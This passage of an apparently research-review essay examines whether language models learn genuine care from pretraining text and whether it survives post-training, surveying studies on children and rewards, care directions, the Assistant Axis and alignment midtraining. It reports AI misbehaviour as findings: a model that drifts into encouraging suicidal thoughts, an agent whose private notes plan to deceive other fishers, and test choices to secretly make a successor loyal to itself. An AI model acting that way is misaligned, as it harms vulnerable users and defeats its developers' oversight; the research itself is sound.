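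The thought experiment is compatible with a weaker claim about origin, that a model's training is evidence about how it will behave in untested cases, because developers don't know what its weights contain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of models trained mainly on text and 30% of models trained heavily on reward follow approval instead of welfare. One model of each kind passes a set of tests that a model following welfare passes 90% of the time and a model following approval passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model follows approval is then about 3% for the text-trained one and 22% for the reward-trained one. With a harder set of tests, which a model following approval passes only 1% of the time, the chance is below half a percent for both. Training history matters less as the tests improve, and it gives no reason to expect different behavior from two models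 known to have identical weights.

### Children who helped for a reward

Psychologists have similarly asked whether children help because they want to or because they gain something from it. According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching and whether or not the person they help thanks them. They also help people who haven't noticed that they need help.

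Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), tested whether payment changes this. An experimenter at a desk dropped objects and reached for them in vain. Depending on their group, children who handed an object back received a cube that worked a jingling machine, thanks and praise, or nothing. After helping five times, each child had nine more chances to help, now with no reward and with an attractive toy they had to leave in order to help. Children who had received nothing helped in 89% of these trials, those who had received praise in 81%, and those who had received cubes in 53%, with 12 children in each group. Of the 36 children, 34 went on helping at least sometimes, and the two who stopped had both received cubes. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that the children had wanted to help from the start and that payment weakened the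 wish.

In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found something similar in 96 three-year-olds who could share marbles, dice and stickers with a puppet. Children who had earned gifts for sharing later shared less than children who had received praise or no reward. In one of the two studies, the puppet gave the gifts and then stopped, so the children might have shared less because it had stopped giving. The effect remained when the experimenter gave the gifts instead. A later replication of the helping study with four-year-olds, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), found that no child who had received a reward stopped helping altogether. In the original study, 10 of the 12 children who had earned cubes hadn't stopped altogether either, so this result is compatible with a decline.

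Generosity learned by imitation can also last. In a study by J. Rushton of 140 children aged 7 to 11, summarised by Florida Tech, those who saw someone donate money to charity were more likely to donate themselves, both immediately and six weeks later. Explaining the importance of donating was less effective.

These results are weak evidence about reward training in language models. The adults told the children about the reward in advance ("For this, you get a cube"). Ulber and colleagues describe an older experiment by Lepper and colleagues in which children who expected a reward for drawing later drew less, whereas children who received the same reward as a surprise did not. A language model in training usually sees no offer of a reward in the conversation, and the score arrives after the reply, so its situation is closer to that of the surprised children.

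The mechanisms also differ. The children's helping fell when the cubes stopped, probably because they had come to see helping as a way to get cubes. Reward training changes a model's weights, which stay as they are when training ends. The simplest expectation is therefore that rewarded helping will increase and stay increased, even without further reward. Under the persona selection model, however, one case might resemble the children's. If the training conversations themselves offered the Assistant payment for kindness, they might be evidence of a character who is kind for money. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on kind replies with such offers and another on the same replies without them, then comparing how each behaves when nobody offers anything.

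### What an experiment can establish about care

The functional account turns much of the dispute into questions researchers can test. Of the three marks of care, holding under pressure is the easiest to establish, because researchers can apply a chosen pressure and measure how much of the care remains. If a model under pressure to stop looking after users keeps doing so in all of 300 randomly chosen conversations of some kind, its true failure rate in such conversations is probably below 1%. But the result covers only that kind and amount of pressure.

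Establishing that care extends to new cases is harder, because no sample covers situations that nobody has thought of. A model's care for students, patients and bereaved customers gives very little evidence of how it would treat people if it were running a power grid.

Experiments can only test whether a model aims at the other person's welfare by eliminating rival explanations one at a time. *From Encoding to Generation* examines whether a model represents the user's emotional state, attends more to emotionally relevant input, and carries the representation into its reply. Positive answers would count against the idea that empathic replies come only from the surface statistics of empathetic language. They would still leave open whether the model tracks the user's welfare, because a student can feel cheerful while her resit deadline passes. Researchers could test this by changing her deadline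 while keeping her mood the same. They could then alter the model's internal representation of her situation to see whether the reply changed.

If the model's reply depended on the user's deadline and not on her mood, a habit of writing gently to sad people could not explain it. If the model also refused to flatter her when raters would have preferred flattery, a drive for the raters' approval could not explain its behaviour either. The behaviour could still come from a mechanism that predicts what a fully informed and well-meaning judge would approve of. No behavioural test could distinguish that mechanism from final concern, meaning concern for the user for her own sake, because such a judge would also want the model to mention the deadline.

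## What human text supplies before any reward

Researchers have to study base models to find out what text alone supplies, and their answer depends on which of three abilities they test. A model *represents* care if its internal activity differs between text about people's suffering or kindness and text about other things. It *predicts* care if it assigns realistic probabilities to how people will treat one another. For a forum thread about a failed nursing exam, that means predicting sympathy, bare facts and jeering in roughly the proportions people post them. It *acts* with care if its own output is good for the person it affects. Learning to predict text should produce the first two abilities, because both help predict the next word. Neither guarantees the third, since a bully probably has both, and a novelist needs both to write a convincing bully.

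### A direction for care

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of care in seven base models and the assistant version of each. They used moral foundations theory from psychology, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The care foundation covers kindness, nurturing and dislike of others' suffering, as well as their opposites, cruelty and violence.

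At each layer of a network, the activity produced by a text is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. Yu and colleagues gave the models about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, plus a control set about breaches of ordinary convention. Subtracting the average point for the control scenarios from the average point for the care scenarios gives a direction in that space. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far along the direction each post fell. If $A$ is the set of scores for care posts and $B$ the set for posts without moral content, the measure of separation is

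$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

$W_1$ is the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match the other set, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a set. If the two sets have the same shape, the result is the gap between their averages, measured in standard deviations.

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed a significant separation, between 0.16 and 0.71. The median across base models was highest for authority (0.39) and lowest for loyalty (0.24), with care in between. These separations are modest. Even for authority, a randomly chosen labelled post scored higher than a control post only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best, which tends to inflate them. But the directions came from tidy single sentences and still worked on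 Reddit posts, which is a fairly demanding test.

Next-word training created these directions, and post-training then changed them in ways that depended on the developer. Separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell for all five foundations, and in Llama-3.1-70B it hardly changed. Post-training also made the Llama models more consistent. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts fell on the wrong side of the control posts in about a third of layers, averaged over the foundations, compared with 4% in the assistant version.

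Care stayed fairly distinct from the other foundations in most of the models, while fairness, loyalty and authority clustered together. Yu and colleagues also used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into many narrower features. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, features close to the care direction responded to text about early childhood and safety policy. In the assistant version, some responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. The assistant version's features seem closer to what a distressed user needs, but the autoencoders for the two versions were trained differently, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between the models.

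In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, adding the foundation's direction to the model's activations changed its answers to a moral questionnaire, nearly in proportion to the amount added. The direction therefore influences what the model writes as well as reflecting what it reads. Still, rating compassion as important on a questionnaire is very different from looking after someone, and people who rate it highly often don't look after others.

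### Emotion concepts

According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers identified 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations follow the emotional tone of a conversation and affect what the model writes. The researchers call them "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

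The critique accepts part of this but makes two objections. First, the representations in Claude are consistent and discrete, whereas human emotions show variable patterns in the brain. Second, emotions in living things reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's representations only adjust its output. The second matters more for care, since someone who cares about a friend in trouble stops attending to other things.

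Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already completed its post-training, so the finding can't show how much came from text. The concept of desperation very probably came from text, because a model needs it to predict what desperate people write.

### Helpful characters in base models

The persona selection model holds that post-training picks out a character that pretraining has already taught. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three assistant models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged each model's activity over its answers in a role to get one point per role. The main difference among the points was almost the same in all three models. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans were at the other. The default Assistant was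 close to the consultants' extreme. The paper defines the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default Assistant.

To test whether this axis predates post-training, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activity of the base versions. They then collected 400 continuations of phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" at each steering strength. When the base versions were steered towards the Assistant end, the speakers in the text were more often therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Fewer described a religious or spiritual purpose.

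The Assistant therefore seems to inherit much of its helpfulness from human characters in the text, and to acquire other associations later, such as being an AI. Because the researchers found the axis in the assistant versions, the steering result shows that the direction already meant something in the base models, but not that it was prominent there. A separate analysis partly addresses this. When they ran the base version of Gemma on text that the assistant version had written, the main dimensions along which the roles differed were nearly identical to those in the assistant version. Neither result shows that a base model is usually at the helpful end of the axis, since the continuations changed because the researchers pushed the model there.

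Post-training leaves the model near that end, but the model can drift away during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The assistants stayed close to their usual position in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever of three models played the user. An assistant's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, and confessions of vulnerability were among the messages that moved it most.

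In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted further with each turn and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. It did not do this when the researchers kept its activity along the axis within the normal range. The same method cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous role, with no loss on four ability tests, including one of emotional intelligence.

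A model can drift away from the Assistant without losing care. In the researchers' tests, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but only the demon often gave harmful replies. In human writing, many kinds of people answer despairing messages, including nurses, old friends and strangers who are also in despair. A model that leaves the professional's role might become any of them. An old friend might help the student more than a consultant, but a fellow sufferer might agree with her that her situation is hopeless.

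### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict people's behaviour. The researchers compiled Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. The experiments include word recognition, gambling, public goods games, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers scored a model on each response by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what the person did, so a lower score means a better prediction.

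Base models nearly always did better than the assistants built from them. Post-training caused a small average loss of 0.11 standard deviations in models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 in models trained to reason. The loss appeared in every kind of experiment and was largest in language and reasoning tasks. It has also grown. Among instruction-trained Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models kept improving. Assistants give less varied answers than people do, which may partly explain the loss, but it can't be the whole explanation because assistants also guessed the most likely human choice less often.

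Human-likeness in this sense differs from kindness, and the two can conflict. In an invented example, 60% of people in a public goods game contribute and 40% keep their money. A model that gives contributing a probability of 0.6 gets an average score of 0.67, while a model that gives it 0.95 scores 1.23, which is much worse. If both models then played the game using those same probabilities, the second would be more generous, even though it predicts people less well. A loss of human-likeness could therefore mean that post-training made a model kinder than people are, less kind, or just odd, and the measure cannot distinguish these.

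The result supports the idea that pretraining teaches a model what people do, including when they are selfish. That knowledge is mostly about people in general. Telling the models a participant's age, gender, education or clinical diagnosis hardly improved their predictions for that person.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model trained further on human responses from part of the dataset. In experiments it had not seen, it predicted people's behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than it had before this training. So further training on human behaviour can bring a model closer to people.

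### Cruelty and indifference in the same text

People write both to comfort strangers and to mock them. Suppose that 70% of replies to students who admit failing an exam are kind on a support board for nurses, but only 20% are on a board where people post others' confessions to laugh at them. A base model that has learned both boards well will reply kindly at the same rate as people on each board. If it sees only the student's message, and nothing in it favours either board, it will reply kindly 45% of the time. All three rates reflect how people write on these boards, not how kind the model itself is.

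Indifference is probably more common in human text than cruelty. Many posts get no answer. When a base model continues the student's message with a timetable, its prediction is bad only if people would have answered her.

Care in the sense of a lasting tendency therefore fits a base model poorly, and the base model's even odds in the coin-flip experiment are consistent with this. A base model learns a collection of caring characters from human text, along with cruel and bored ones, and learns to predict well where each is likely to appear.

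### Text that changes conduct

Text can still affect how a model acts without any reward for its behavior. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 machine-written articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents. The sets covered the same tasks and differed only in the reasons they gave for people using AI. In one, for example, researchers use it for literature reviews that make findings accessible to the public. In another, they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. The other two described people pursuing legitimate ambitions or simply finishing a task. Below, the prosocial models are the copies trained on text about helpful users, and the antisocial models are those trained on text about exploitative users.

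The models then played a trust game. Each model started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player. The amount tripled, and the other player could return some of it. In some rounds a random device set the return instead, though the rest of the money still went to a player. The table gives the average amount sent after the model had seen ten past exchanges.

| Who decides the return | Past record | Prosocial model | Antisocial model |
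|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model sent plenty of money to a device with a bad record but almost none to a person with the same record, and it was especially reluctant to send money to users of AI. Trusting another player with money doesn't necessarily show care, since sending it can be a way to earn more. A version in which the other player can return nothing comes closer to testing generosity. The prosocial model gave more on average to a user of AI assistants in that version, but copies of the antisocial model varied a lot.

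The antisocial model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, against at most 2% for the other models, and gave less help with them. But it gave more help with malicious requests, with an average assistance score of 0.27, compared with 0.03 for the original model. Documents about exploitative users seem to have lowered its opinion of people and its concern about what they do to others.

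In a fishing simulation, five agents share a lake of 100 tons, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to 100. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock never runs out. Kumar and colleagues put one antisocial agent among four copies of the original model, and the antisocial agent took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. If the other four take 10 tons each that month, the lake recovers only to about 73 tons, and it would be empty in the third month even if everyone then took 10. None of the 15 groups with an antisocial agent lasted the full twelve months. In every run, the antisocial agent's private notes for the first month contained a plan to mislead the others.

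Training on documents about kind users did not make the model cooperate better. With a prosocial agent in the same position, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. Groups made up entirely of prosocial agents lasted in only 6 of 15 runs, while the original model lasted in all five. The document training caused some formatting failures and lowered some benchmark scores, which may explain part of the drop. The original model was also already cooperating about as well as the game allows, so the training had little room to improve it.

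Several controls narrow down the cause. The effects mostly remained when Kumar and colleagues removed descriptions of how assistants behave. Training on documents about misaligned AI from Tice and colleagues produced a different pattern, and 5 of 15 groups with such an agent lasted the year. Training on accounts of undeserved misfortune did not produce the suspicion either, so gloomy text is not enough to cause it. When antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary web text.

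It is unclear how descriptions of users led the model to behave badly. Under the persona selection model, text about exploitative people could make an exploitative character more probable. All four trained models moved away from the original model along the Assistant Axis, the antisocial one furthest. But limiting that movement barely changed the models' beliefs or how much money they sent, so if a change of character is responsible, this axis doesn't capture it. Small pushes along emotion directions also had little effect.

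The same experiments on another open model, an assistant version of OLMo, gave mostly similar results. Its antisocial version sent strangers less money than its prosocial version did, as in Qwen, but expected slightly more back. Both models had been through post-training before they were trained on the documents. The experiments therefore show that next-word training on descriptions of people can change an assistant's conduct, but not how much the billions of ordinary descriptions in pretraining had already shaped it.

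## Whether care learned from text survives later training

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson changed an assistant's conduct with documents alone, but they added the documents after post-training. A developer who wanted a more caring assistant would more naturally add them earlier, as midtraining. The model would then train on thousands or millions of example answers and preference pairs that have little to do with care. In some experiments that follow roughly this order, most of the effect lasts, and in others it fades.

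A model's score can fall even if the model keeps what the documents taught, because later training also changes how well it answers questions of any kind. A better measure is the model's lead in score over a copy that had the same later training but different documents, or none.

### Documents about animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion toward animals, partly because ordinary assistant training seldom touches on it, so the effect of extra text is easier to see. They had a language model write about 3,000 policy memos, research abstracts, news articles and similar documents. In one memo to a city's planning commission, the model made up a figure that welfare-conscious design cuts the displacement of foxes by 65%. The memo also mentions research in which AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy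 for animals. None of the documents contains a moral instruction to care about animals.

The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open assistant from Meta, to predict the documents. They trained another copy on a similar number of short conversations in which an assistant answers a question about animals compassionately.

Both copies then took ANIMA, a 26-question test. In one question, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park, and in another, a marine biologist wonders whether to collect dozens of a newly discovered deep-sea creature. A good answer notices the possible harm to the animals and suggests ways to reduce it, and it can also consider people's interests without losing points. Another language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it raised large-scale harm to animals that the question had left out. The researchers then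 trained both copies on ordinary examples unrelated to animals and repeated the test.

| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that documents were more robust than conversations, but the table doesn't support this. The document-trained copy's lead over the other copy shrank from 36 points to 6 and then to half a point. Over that period it lost 25 points, while the other gained 11.

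That gain is odd, since the later examples had nothing to do with animals. ANIMA must partly measure skill at answering questions, because the base version of the same Llama model scored 10.2%, and 5,000 ordinary examples raised its score to between 17% and 20% without any documents about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that differences in structure between their conversations and the later examples also contributed.

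The comparison also favoured the documents at the start. The copy trained on conversations learned only from the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens and came to about 0.19 million tokens about compassion. The copy trained on documents learned from 5.12 million, about 27 times as many. Its early lead may therefore come from the amount of text and not its form. By the end, the copy trained on conversations did just as well with far less text.

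A comparison with documents on another subject gives a more hopeful result. The researchers trained another copy on documents about urban density, which they chose as a politically similar subject, and then on the same 5,000 unrelated examples. It scored 44.8%, while a copy trained on the animal documents and the same examples scored 55.7%, so a lead of 11 points survived. The advantage of documents over conversations disappeared, perhaps because both had left a similar amount of compassion behind.

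### What the animal test measures

The documents presented compassion as useful, with planning that considered animals producing better crops, more innovation and more efficient cities. As the section on genuineness noted, text of this kind could teach a model to care about animals only as a means to other ends, and ANIMA would have trouble detecting this. One criterion is whether the answer offers less harmful alternatives at little additional cost. A model that had only learned that protecting animals is useful would meet this criterion, but would not protect them when doing so became expensive.

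Some other questions came closer to testing final concern by offering the model more mathematical ability in exchange for some of its compassion. On one such question, models refused only about 20% of the time, with or without the document training. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh also describe the document-trained models as warier of such deals on average, so the evidence is mixed.

Concern for animals may have extended to people. The model trained on documents about animals scored higher on questions about human compassion than the one trained on documents about urban density, both before and after later training. In one question, a parent thinks a daughter's coming out as transgender is a phase. But only a handful of questions covered human compassion, and many replies in this experiment turned into gibberish, so the result is only a hint that care for one group can spread to another.

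The grader is another weakness, since nobody has checked its scores against those of human experts. If it gives higher scores to a certain style of moral discussion, training on memos written in that style will raise the model's score even if the model has not become more attentive.

### Helpful answers and computer code

The first study used a general mixture of unrelated examples. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the subject of the unrelated examples matters. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 documents about compassion toward animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general help, such as brainstorming, summaries and answers to open questions, and another on 5,000 programming examples. They also ran RL on other copies, using 1,500 prompts of either general or programming questions. The table gives the models'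 scores on a later version of ANIMA with 30 English questions.

| Subject of later training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| General help | 35.7% | 15.4% |
| Programming | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Fine-tuning on general help removed about two fifths of the score. Fine-tuning on programming raised it slightly, but that could easily be chance. The pattern also held on 84 questions in other languages, although all the later training examples were in English. On those questions, the score was 38.6% without later training, 22.9% after general help and 48.6% after programming.

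In one question, the manager of a cattle property asks how to deal with several hundred wild horses. The model trained on general help recommended culling and fences, and gave a cost per head for shooting from the air. The model trained on code also called culling the most effective option, but it discussed how hard it is to cull humanely and added fertility control and adoption. Both answers give usable advice, but only the code-trained model's answer considers the horses' welfare.

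Other answers suggest that general-help training damaged more than compassion. When asked about a distressed colleague whom everyone was blaming for a lost client, the model produced academic jargon and no advice. About a tenth of its sampled answers contained garbled text. ANIMA also includes control questions, which check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly cannot feel. The model's score on these fell from 56% to 22% after general-help training and rose to 78% after programming training. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that a model that has become worse at answering will also look less compassionate. The general-help examples, from a set called Dolly, contain known errors and badly written replies.

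Because the experiment covered only two subjects, it also cannot show whether general help is unusually harmful or programming is unusually safe. Training on mathematics or randomly chosen web text would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

### How far to trust the reinforcement learning result

Even programming RL appears to have halved the score, but the size of the drop depends on which questions were used. Seawell and colleagues describe the test in two ways. Their summary table labels the RL scores as covering all 114 questions in every language, while the main text, a footnote and an appendix give the same 30 English questions as before. The model without later training would have scored only about 44% on all 114, so on that set programming RL would have lowered the score by 14 points rather than 30. The smaller English set is more likely, because the footnote describes the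 calculation in detail.

The two RL runs also used different reward models, which might explain the gap between them instead of the difference in subject. Seawell and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on people's preferences don't reward unrequested concern about animals and may even penalize it. That would fit the earlier reweighting formula, in which an answer gains probability only if its reward is above average. But nobody measured how the reward models scored compassionate answers.

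An experiment in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study had the opposite result. They trained a base model on 5,400 compassion documents and then applied either supervised fine-tuning or RL. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion score, whereas RL did not, even though it used the same helpfulness reward model as the run that ended with a score of 15.4%. The studies differ in their prompts and number of documents, and either difference could explain the opposite results. These experiments therefore don't show that RL for helpfulness generally removes compassion that a model learned from text.

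A broader test of moral reasoning raises another doubt, because its results varied too much between runs to support a claim about moral reasoning in general. In the first run, on 67 English questions, the programming model scored 71.9% and the general-help model 46.4%, a gap of 25.5 points. When Seawell and colleagues ran the test again with Malay and Hindi versions included, the overall difference disappeared, which they attributed mainly to poor answers in Hindi. But the gap on the English questions alone had also shrunk, to 2.8 points. The gap on the animal questions was steadier, at 30 points in one analysis and 32 in another.

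### Documents throughout pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a much larger experiment, which studied how AI systems behave rather than compassion. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, about 1% of the text was added documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes decision and act well, often after considering the alternative. A second model got the same amount of text about AI systems that act badly, and a third was trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out.

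In the test, the model chooses between two actions as an AI. In one question, it is designing its successor and can either build in the goals its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the model. When trained on ordinary web text, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

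Tice and colleagues had written the documents around the situations in these questions, so the model could have learned the right answers without learning much else. To test this, they held out 1,503 questions that had no matching documents, and the rate on those fell from 40% to 6%. But the held-out questions came from textbook material on AI safety and cover similar risks, so they only test whether the learning carries over to fairly similar situations.

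The models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference optimization on about 260,000 pairs, roughly Olmo 3's procedure without its RL stage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. A 25-point gap remained after more than 400 times as many example conversations as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used in their longest run.

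Tice and colleagues also added the documents at different stages. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when told only that it was an AI assistant, which is the closest match to the test given before post-training. The last column compares each model's lead over the model without the documents, before and after post-training.

| When the documents came | Before post-training | After post-training | Share of lead kept |
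|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 41% | n/a |
| Throughout, 5.5 billion tokens | 9% | 12% | 81% |
| Midtraining only, 0.5 billion tokens | 6% | 20% | 54% |
| Final stage only, 0.5 billion tokens | 1% | 14% | 61% |

Adding documents late had the largest immediate effect, which also faded the most, though a lead of over 20 points remained. This resembles the animal studies, where a short burst of documents produced a large gain and much of it soon disappeared. The model that saw the documents throughout kept more of its lead, but it also saw 11 times as much of this text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of early exposure from that of greater exposure.

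The effect of documents about badly behaved AI did not persist in the same way. Adding them late still raised the rate after post-training, from 41% to about 47%, but including them throughout pretraining lowered it to 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make it easier for post-training to target, and cite Li and colleagues (2025) in support. If that is right, the cruelty in human text could be of some use, since a model would need to represent cruelty clearly before a developer could train it to avoid it. One unexpected result is thin support for the idea, particularly as the researchers trained each model only once.

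### Where the difference disappeared

The questions about AI conduct cover deception, power and shutdown, which are only loosely related to caring for people. Tice and colleagues also gave their models a personality test that is more relevant to care. In one question, a person asks whether it is acceptable to destroy someone's business as payback, and two of the four answers encourage some form of revenge. Before post-training, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI scored lower on psychopathy and on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people, than the model trained on ordinary text. Post-training removed most of these differences.

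Washing out can therefore mean two things. In the fox question, later training may remove an attentive habit that the documents had taught. In the revenge question, later training seems to have taught nearly every model the decent answer, so the documents no longer made a difference. Reporting only the lead doesn't distinguish these cases, though they have very different effects on the person asking for advice.

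Tice and colleagues also found that the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from training on a narrow harmful task. The surviving lead is evidence of resistance to ordinary assistant training, but it gives no reason to expect resistance to harmful training.

### Whether models return to what pretraining taught

Some researchers expect behaviour learned in pretraining to return after later training. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. They call this *elasticity*, as in a spring. If it applied to care, an assistant whose concern came mostly from human text might regain it after other training had weakened it, while care that came only from post-training would be lost first. Brazilek and Tidmarsh read the same work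 as showing that additional fine-tuning quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour from pretraining is far more durable.

Tice and colleagues tested for this effect by training their finished assistants on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models stayed at about their level after post-training and did not move back towards their earlier rates.

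The test was mild because nothing in the new text contradicted what post-training had taught. The models had already seen the multiple-choice questions, and the Python examples came from the same collection as their post-training data. For the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI, a return to its earlier rate would also have been hard to detect, because the rate was 9% before post-training and 12% after. The results are more informative for the other models, whose rates had changed more during post-training. They suggest that ordinary further training doesn't make a model revert, but they don't show what would happen if a developer trained directly against the model's behaviour.

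A disposition that seems to have gone may only be hidden. Seawell and colleagues cite Kotha and colleagues (2024), who argue that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's knowledge in place and changes which task the model infers it is doing. On that reading, the model that advised shooting the horses could still produce the more considerate answer but no longer treats the question as calling for it. This agrees with the persona selection model, in which post-training makes some characters less likely without deleting them.

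To test whether any care survived, researchers could take a model whose compassion faded during later training and retrain it on a small number of compassion documents. They would also train a model that had never seen such documents on the same number. If the first model improved much faster, some effect of its original training probably survived. Neither animal study tried this.

### Example answers and preference pairs

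Both animal studies found large losses after supervised fine-tuning, which fits the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that this stage influences a model's positions most. Among the examples related to the topics they studied, 72.3% of those in WildChat took a neutral position and 67% of those in Alpaca took a supportive one. Each set had moved models toward the position that most of these examples took, even though both sets are meant to teach models to follow instructions.

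The same could happen with care. When a developer trains a model on clear, correct answers to practical questions, those answers also teach it how much attention to pay to the person asking. If most of them go straight to the facts, the model will learn to do the same, and the attentiveness it learned from kinder forum posts will fade, even though nobody intended it.

Bhatia and colleagues tested what preference optimization can do when the data do contain a difference in values. They built 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The effect depended heavily on the optimization method. The figures below are for immigration, in a small Llama model.

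- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL method with a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, left the probability of a supportive answer almost unchanged, at 0.00 with one labelling and −0.02 with the other. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.
- SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the earlier model and stops pushing once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin, raised support by 0.15.
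- DPO raised support by 0.53 when the training data favoured it. When the data favoured opposition, which the model had seldom expressed, DPO moved it only part of the way.

The reweighting formula suggests a similar explanation for DPO's uneven result, in which the same training can make an existing leaning dominant but fail to reverse an opposing one. For example, if training multiplies the odds of a preferred position by 7.4, a position that starts at 60% rises to 92%, while one that starts at 10% reaches only 45%.

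If care behaves like these positions, a model that already leans towards attentive replies should keep that leaning through ordinary preference training, and strengthen it quickly if raters favour attentiveness. If training on example answers has removed the leaning, it would be harder to restore. However, Bhatia and colleagues measured political opinions and deliberately set aside what the models had learned in pretraining. Training a model to oppose immigration in an essay is also simpler than training it to notice that someone is in trouble.

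### What could explain the split

The studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to settle why the effects of text lasted in one and faded in others. Still, some explanations fit better than others.

The simplest explanation is how much document text each study used. Tice and colleagues used up to 5.5 billion tokens of documents, about a thousand times as many as the first animal study. But relative to later training, the documents made up a smaller share in the study where the effect lasted. In Tice and colleagues' final-stage condition, half a billion tokens of documents were followed by about four billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, and 61% of the lead remained. In the animal study, where the effect faded, 5.12 million tokens of documents were followed by 5,000 examples. Those examples would have needed to average about 1,000 tokens each to match the documents, and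 ordinary answers are usually much shorter. If amount is the explanation, it has to be the absolute amount, or the variety of situations covered, rather than the documents' share of all the text.

More text isn't always better. Tice and colleagues also made over 800 million tokens of fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories improved the model's choices much less than documents that described AI behaviour in the tested situations. This is a reason for caution about the proposal by Marks and colleagues to give models better role models in stories. Much of the text in such stories is plot and scenery, and a small model may not apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about its own successor.

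Brazilek and Tidmarsh attribute the difference to order. In their main comparison, they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from models that were not. Order may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh's own experiment with a base model also showed a large loss after supervised fine-tuning.

The training method might matter too. Both animal studies used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, whereas Tice and colleagues trained whole models from scratch. A disposition stored in a small set of added weights may be easier to disturb than one spread through the network during pretraining, but none of the studies varied the training method.

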